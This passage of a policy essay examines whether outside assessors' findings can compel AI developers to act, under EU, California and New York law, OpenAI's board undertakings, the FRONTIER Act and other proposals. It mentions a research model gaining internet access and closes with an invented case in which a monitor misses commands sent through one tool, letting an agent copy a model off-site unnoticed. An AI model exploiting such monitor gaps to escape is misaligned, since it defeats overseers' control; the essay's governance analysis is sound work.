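METR and Redwood told OpenAI that its monitoring system had gaps, but neither could have forced the company to fix them, and hardly anyone in the United States could. California can seek a fine when a developer breaks its own published safety rules, and New York will be able to from January 2027. The European Union can go further and order a developer to make a model safer or withdraw it. None of their laws requires a developer to act simply because an outside assessor has found a fault.

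### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, reduce *systemic risks* (such as large-scale harm to public health or safety), protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

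Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 then lets it tell the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk the evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

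These instructions are enforceable orders, though the Act calls them "requests". A developer that ignores one, refuses access or supplies false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. However, a developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval before it releases a model.

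Outside experts can formally start this process only through a scientific panel chosen by the Commission. The panel can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then investigate, but doesn't have to. An assessor invited by a developer, such as Apollo, has no comparable role.

The July 2025 code of practice for the EU's AI Act is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find anyone suitable after a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days.

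Signatories also send the AI Office their own report on the model, along with any reports the outside evaluators have written. The code's main strength is that it gets findings to a regulator that can act on them. But the developer picks the evaluators and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer that receives a damning report must therefore pass it on and take it into account, which is a weaker duty than having to fix the fault.

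There seems to have been no public fine or recall in the first four months of enforcement, but that is too short a time to judge a regulator. Under-reporting is a more immediate problem. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving the software distribution service RubyGems. The company also has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about what developers must report may be part of the reason.

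### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies mainly on developers' own promises. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 operations.

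Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*).

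The framework matters most for an outside review because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An assessor's recommendation therefore has legal force only where the developer had already promised in its framework to do what the assessor recommends.

Developers have a reason to promise little when their promises are legally binding. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy, which he takes as evidence that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real". A kinder explanation is that any lawyer would advise a client to keep its legally binding promises narrow. Either way, the state may be enforcing the weaker document. The $1 million penalty is also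 small, since a company with annual sales of $50 billion takes in that much roughly every ten minutes.

California's SB 53 makes developers describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require audits. The legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. That bill would have required third-party audits and banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

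In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, which set standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems (MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026). Standards like these can make a finding easier to trust, but they don't by themselves oblige a developer to act on it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that how California applies its rules will matter elsewhere too.

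New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature first passed a version that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban. As in California, an assessor's finding triggers a legal duty only if it reveals a reportable incident or a failure to follow the developer's published framework.

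### Boards and attorneys general

A company's directors can act faster than any of these officials. OpenAI's board, for example, could accept an assessor's recommendation and order the change the same day.

At OpenAI this power has some legal backing. The company began as a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. To satisfy them, it agreed to keep its Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit foundation that controls the business. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the business's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

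On the five-level scale, a decision by the committee counts as adoption. OpenAI's undertakings are stronger than an ordinary corporate promise because an attorney general could probably go to court if the company broke them. But they don't oblige the committee to act on an assessor's findings. The strongest measure they name is a halt to releases, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal one. The attorneys general of both states are also elected, so a successor might take less interest in the undertakings.

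The people involved also know one another well. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of that attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the foundation's board. METR said he joined after the investigation finished. This doesn't show that anyone softened the report, but the committee could avoid such doubts by also hearing from reviewers with no ties to the board.

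| Existing power | Level of authority | What an outside finding triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU instruction to fix, restrict or withdraw a model | Enforceable order | The AI Office may investigate |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, close to a duty to respond | The developer passes on the report and takes it into account |
| California's SB 53 | Enforceable, but mostly covers the developer's own promises | Nothing, unless it reveals an incident or a broken promise |
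| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Adoption | The committee may require changes |

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has shown that a developer can pause training. Axios reported that on 18 August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. In its November account of how it manages frontier risk, OpenAI said it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It said a central system can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

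Stopping therefore seems technically possible and unlikely to ruin a developer. But OpenAI itself decided to stop both times, and as far as outsiders know, it also decided when it was safe to resume. The operator of the Millstone nuclear plant, by contrast, could not restart its reactors until its regulator voted to allow it.

Anthropic made a similar decision in November, when it postponed the first stage of training for its next model from that month to January to improve the model's security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company went public. The rise may have had other causes, but the delay evidently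 didn't make investors panic.

A White House official told Curi that companies worried about their models have "every right, reason and ability" to slow them down. Companies do have that ability, but they may use it only when their own managers are frightened, so an assessor's fears alone may not be enough to make them stop.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the one-page agreement is voluntary and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

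*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check whether it all works. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and is responsible for getting problems fixed.

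This is a sensible way to get findings adopted, but nobody outside the company can require it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and a test that suit it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He or a later president could drop it without asking Congress, and a signatory could leave without breaking the law. Amodei signed and has praised the accord, but he argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

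### The FRONTIER Act

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department, who would license *independent verification organisations*. Every developer that has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to hire one of these organisations.

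The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. At least every six months it would send the same report to the government and the developer simultaneously. Lori Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out what follows:

- within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections
- within seven more days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough
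- within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

This is a stronger duty to respond than the one American accident investigators rely on, because the reviewer judges the answer within a week and the regulator sees the judgement. The government could also order an extra assessment to check whether the developer had made the corrections. If officials thought a developer had redacted too much, the Under Secretary would review the redactions, whereas at OpenAI the company usually has the final say.

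The fine for breaking these rules is up to $1 million per violation per day. But a developer that replied on time and said it would do nothing would seem to have complied, because the bill only requires it to answer the recommendations. Only an emergency order could make the developer stop.

Under the FRONTIER Act, as described in the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a fresh finding. Each order would state the conditions for lifting it, so meeting them would become a condition of operation. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

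The threshold is high. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident involving weapons, serious crimes by an unsupervised model, or loss of control. If the developer challenged the order, the secretary would have to justify it, whereas the operator of a nuclear plant has to show that its reactor is safe. The federal government would have few ways to compel a developer to fix a serious fault that was not yet about to cause a catastrophe. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that advocated this kind of verification and supports the bill, wants officials to have tools for closing gaps earlier.

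The developer would also choose and pay its own verifier, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there. Fathom wants verifiers to compete and expects the government to revoke the licences of bad ones. That may work if officials often repeat the verifiers' tests, but otherwise verifiers could compete by being lenient. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, so fear of being sued would do little to keep them careful. Congress's auditors would at least report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

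A new administration could weaken the Act without repealing it. The president appoints the commerce secretary, who would choose the Under Secretary and issue any emergency orders. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. The concern is realistic, since PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's existing AI safety centre were reporting to the White House. State attorneys general could still sue developers for fines under the Act but could not issue emergency orders. The Act would also bar states from adding their own rules on auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, a clause its drafters aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

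OpenAI supports the idea of compulsory third-party reviews, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the bill in November and said it might join a package eligible for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body in July 2026. By September, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before release.

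Hassabis bases his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it through fees, and a federal agency supervises it. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them, and expulsion is severe because the law requires most brokerage firms to belong. Without a similar law, an AI body could test a model and criticise its developer, but the developer could leave the body and release the model anyway.

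Industry funding would make such a body depend less on the president and Congress and more on the companies it tests. A new administration could still influence it through whichever agency supervised it. The body would avoid some of the conflict of interest in the FRONTIER Act if it chose its own testers and all its members had to pay regardless of the results.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the plan he published on 30 November an early outline of possible legislation. The plan has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety.

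Developers would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or other testers would examine it, and the authorities could block a model that posed unacceptable risks (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*). They could also stop training if a model passed certain capability thresholds and its safeguards had not kept up. The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop training only when a catastrophe was imminent.

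A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait and exempts safety work.

Developers have disagreed about whether to give anyone the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's earlier federal proposal did not let the evaluator block a release, while Anthropic proposed a testing system in which the government could block or reverse one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that governments and industry make sure evaluators have funding.

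| | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company | Presumably the company | No outsider can stop anything |
| FRONTIER Act | Each company, from licensed verifiers | The company | Commerce secretary can stop training, release or internal use if catastrophe is imminent |
| Hassabis's body | Probably the body itself | Probably its members, as at FINRA | Depends on what Congress allows |
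| Amodei's plan | Government, or testers it licenses | Government and industry | Government can block training or release |

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. This would give his plan some protection from a change of administration. If a president told federal officials to enforce the law leniently, California could still pass a stricter law and injured people could still sue.

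Passing any of this will be difficult. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives. A bill normally needs 60 senators to get past a filibuster, which he thinks is probably possible. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even then, Trump's officials would enforce the law until January 2029. Wiblin sees a better chance for narrower measures, such as requiring developers to protect their models from theft.

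### Objections and replies

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, calls Hassabis's standards body "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He argues in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, that testing would delay models, that the body would lead to regulatory capture, and that China would win.

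Any system that requires approval before release will be slow if the regulator has too few testers. Such delays are much less of a concern under the FRONTIER Act, which would let a developer release a model without waiting for its verifier. Regulators can also act quickly when they have to, as the FAA did when it grounded Boeing's planes within a day.

Some critics fear regulatory capture, in which large developers help write rules that only they can afford to follow. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring verification only from companies with billions in revenue. A regulator that is too friendly to those companies is probably the bigger danger, since few people can assess a model and many of them have worked for a developer. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei doesn't say who would control the officials with power to shut a model down. The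 FRONTIER Act's time limits, court review and reports to Congress would be a reasonable start.

Competition from China is a stronger objection to delays. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. A 90-day wait is half of a six-month lead, and developers would face a new wait with each much stronger model. They could still sell the new model during the wait and use older ones for research. Amodei would also block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, to preserve the lead that the delays would shorten. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that rules should not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers and countries. A law that binds every American developer protects cautious developers from domestic rivals, but only an agreement with China could give cautious countries similar protection.

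Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the voluntary process the government agreed with developers in August 2026 remain confidential. Nolan (2026) described unhappiness among smaller developers in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The exact tests should be hidden because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass them, but this doesn't justify hiding who did the testing or what evidence the developer refused to hand over. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to rely on faith in institutions when it could have evidence that others can verify.

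There is no agreed standard for when a model is safe enough. The FRONTIER Act's test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, favors leaving detailed technical standards out of the law because licensed verifiers can update their methods as models change. That is a good reason to keep methods flexible, but a developer could still look for the verifier with the lowest safety standard. Regulators could begin with faults that can be identified without agreeing on what is safe enough, such as a monitor that fails to record what it should.

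Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would also need someone to decide which models are too powerful, so it would depend on honest assessors at least as much as Amodei's plan does.

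### A fault found on a Monday

In an invented example, a large developer plans to give a new model to 2,000 of its engineers on Friday. A monitor is supposed to record every command that the model's agents send to the company's computers. On Monday, an outside assessor plants 50 forbidden commands, and the monitor misses the 12 sent through one common tool. An agent using that tool could copy the model to another computer without anyone noticing. The managers promise to fix the monitor within a month, but not before the launch.

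In California, the outcome depends on the developer's published framework. If it says that no model goes into internal use until the monitors pass a test, launching on Friday breaks the law, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million. If it says only that managers will consider the test results, they can launch. The developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so officials might not read about the fault until long after Friday. The fault probably isn't a reportable incident, because the assessor planted the commands and no model has escaped. An employee responsible for safety could warn the attorney general and be legally protected from retaliation, but that protection probably wouldn't cover the assessor, who isn't an employee.

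European law might not apply on Friday. The AI Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes models used purely for internal processes, unless they affect people's rights or are essential to a product or service for others. A model that writes the company's software might or might not be excluded. If the Act does apply, the AI Office could demand information and evaluate the model, but somebody would first have to tell it about the fault, and it would be unlikely to finish by Friday. If the Act doesn't apply until the developer sells the model six months later, the assessor's report would probably reach the AI Office then, after the agents had been running inside the company all that time.

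Under Amodei's plan, the developer would have to complete a risk assessment before Friday, and an embedded evaluator would have enough access to see whether it mentioned the 12 missed commands. The government could block the launch if it judged the safeguards too weak for a model this capable. Even after the repair, the model could not help build its successors for another two or three months. But someone has to decide whether missing 12 of 50 commands is bad enough to stop a launch, and thezvi asks who would judge whether an assessment is good enough. If Congress left that decision to the developer, the engineers could still get the model on Friday.
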